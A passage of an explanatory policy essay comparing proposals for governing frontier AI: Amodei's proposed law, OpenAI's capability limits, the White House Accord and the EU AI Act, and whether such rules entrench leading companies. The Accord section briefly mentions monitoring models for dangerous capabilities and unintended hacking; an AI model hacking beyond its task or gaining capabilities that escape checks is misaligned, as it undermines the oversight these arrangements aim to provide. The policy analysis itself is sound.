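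Such a law could bind every American frontier developer, and perhaps foreign ones that sell in the United States. It would not bind a Chinese developer that trains its models at home. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese companies by other means, including export controls, and using part of America's lead to be careful. The size of that lead therefore limits how much caution the law can sustain. If the best developer beyond the law's reach is six months behind, the developers it binds can slow down by about six months in total before caution again puts them at a competitive disadvantage. They may have somewhat longer if that developer relies on copying them.

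Amodei's reasoning about China is also open to dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If a small Chinese lead would be less dangerous than Amodei thinks, democratic countries could safely slow down more than he proposes.

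### OpenAI's proposed limits

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind, and said its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

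Pachocki suggests perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At a probability of one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and outsiders can check it if they can run the model on text it has not seen. But developers also train models to use tools and carry out long tasks, which can make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

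The proposal doesn't yet bind anyone. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Foreign companies could join, and in September Altman had urged countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be among the easiest to check but the hardest to correct, because a developer that released one above the limit could not take it back.

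### The White House Accord

The Accord is the only one of these arrangements that several competitors have signed. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised 17 days earlier. That looks like a quick success for the race to the top, although the summer's security incidents had put every company under pressure to act.

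The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, during both training and use
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

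In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. But they have set no date for finishing an audit, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

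An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The Accord therefore calls for all six companies to have a process for managing risk, but it doesn't set a common level of precaution. It also doesn't guarantee auditors the employee-like access that Amodei proposed.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

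Its coverage is also incomplete. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). No Chinese developer signed either, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China on the subject.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Foreign developers | Open-weight developers | Legal force |
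|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Anthropic now, others if governments require it | Only if a government requires it | Evaluators could watch training but not later use | None |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | Frontier developers under US law | Perhaps those that sell in the US | Possible before release | None until Congress acts |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers that agree | Only if they agree | Easy to check, impossible to recall | None |
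| White House Accord | Six American companies | No | Only those that signed, such as Nvidia | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer their most capable models in the EU | Yes, if they do so | Yes, for the same models | Fines |

The EU's law has the widest reach of the five, and it binds Chinese and open-weight developers as firmly as American ones. But a company that doesn't need European customers can ignore it, and copies of an open model can reach Europe without the developer's help.

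### Whether floors protect the leaders

A rule that protects the public can also protect the companies already at the top. Trent says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei asked for a slower race while his own company was winning it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

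A regulatory floor can favour large companies, partly because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than a tenth of a percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies away from the frontier, which would partly address this problem, and California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company that found a much cheaper way to train models could reach the frontier before the rules applied to it.

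An agreement on pace raises a more serious problem, because competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly can save on research while customers wait longer for something better. Antitrust law exists to prevent that kind of bargain. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Gan's model gives the suspicion some support, because the common rule that makes catastrophe so much less likely also maximizes the developers' joint profits. Developers might therefore want such a rule for selfish reasons, although it would still reduce the risk. That possible self-interest is a good reason for a public authority to set the pace instead of the companies.

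In *An open letter to Dario*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes the opposite remedy, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He says this would slow the race at real cost to Anthropic. It would probably reduce the profit from being first, since anyone could run the winner's model. But it would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and because the law would exempt internal models, a developer could keep its strongest system to itself.

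How much a legal floor entrenches the leader depends on its design. If a developer is six months ahead and the law limits how fast everyone may improve, it will stay about six months ahead. If the law instead stops everyone at a fixed level until safeguards improve, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. Amodei's speed limit therefore favors the leader more than OpenAI's thresholds do. But having no limit could favor the leader even more, because a leader whose AI systems improve themselves might gain a permanent lead.
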